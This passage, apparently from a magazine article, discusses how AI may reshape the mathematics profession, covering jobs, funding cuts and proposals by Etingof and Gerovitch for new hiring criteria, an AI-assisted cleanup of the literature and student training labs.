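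Tsimerman expects that the profession won't exist in its present form. Tasmin, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, expects early-career mathematicians to leave en masse within five years. There is no evidence yet of departures on that scale, and people who have become less likely to stay may not leave. Some mathematicians have already moved from universities to AI companies, as Quanta Magazine reported in April. The survey can't show whether students will follow, because all its respondents were still in the field.

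Jobs may disappear for financial reasons even if people want to stay. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between giving a professor $2,000 of AI and hiring a postdoc for $40,000 a year. A White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions used AI in mathematics as a case study. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the same panel as Venkatesh that cuts to graduate programmes and science funding had already begun, and that people were using AI as a pretext for them. If Vakil is right, the profession could shrink even if machines can't replace mathematicians.

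### Credit, hiring and the big cleanup

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT have made some of the most detailed proposals for how mathematicians could adapt. They expect demand for mathematicians to continue, partly because students will still want human teachers and because donors have endowed some posts specifically for mathematics. They also compare expertise to a fire department, which a town keeps trained because nobody knows when it will be needed.

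Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians must give up what they call the ownership culture, in which the first person to prove a theorem has a lasting claim to it and builds a career from such claims. If AI does most of the work, the claims mean much less. In the summary of their paper, they propose that hiring committees value a theorem proved with a lot of AI help as much as one proved without it. Committees would judge candidates mainly by talks, interviews and long conversations, looking for broad knowledge, good judgement and the ability to explain. A doctoral thesis would no longer have to contain the first proof of anything, as long as it had original ideas, questions or connections.

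Etingof and Gerovitch also propose a "big cleanup" of the existing literature. Mathematicians would use AI to find errors, gaps, clashing conventions and results that several people had discovered under different names, then write readable accounts to accompany the formal proofs. The errors found in the classification of finite simple groups suggest that there is plenty to find. For training students, Etingof and Gerovitch propose small labs in which a group first discusses a problem without AI and takes notes. The group's leader then gives the notes to an AI system, and the students divide up its answer, check it and argue about it. The students would learn to judge a machine's work after thinking about the problem themselves.

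These are still proposals, and the existing system is hard to change. Some survey respondents report that students who use AI heavily are publishing more, which makes their records look stronger. Others fear that employers will soon expect dozens of papers from each applicant. Judging people by conversation would help a student whose papers a machine could have written, but it takes time. A committee that spent an hour with each of 400 applicants would need ten working weeks, so it would still have to reject most of them based on their papers and letters.
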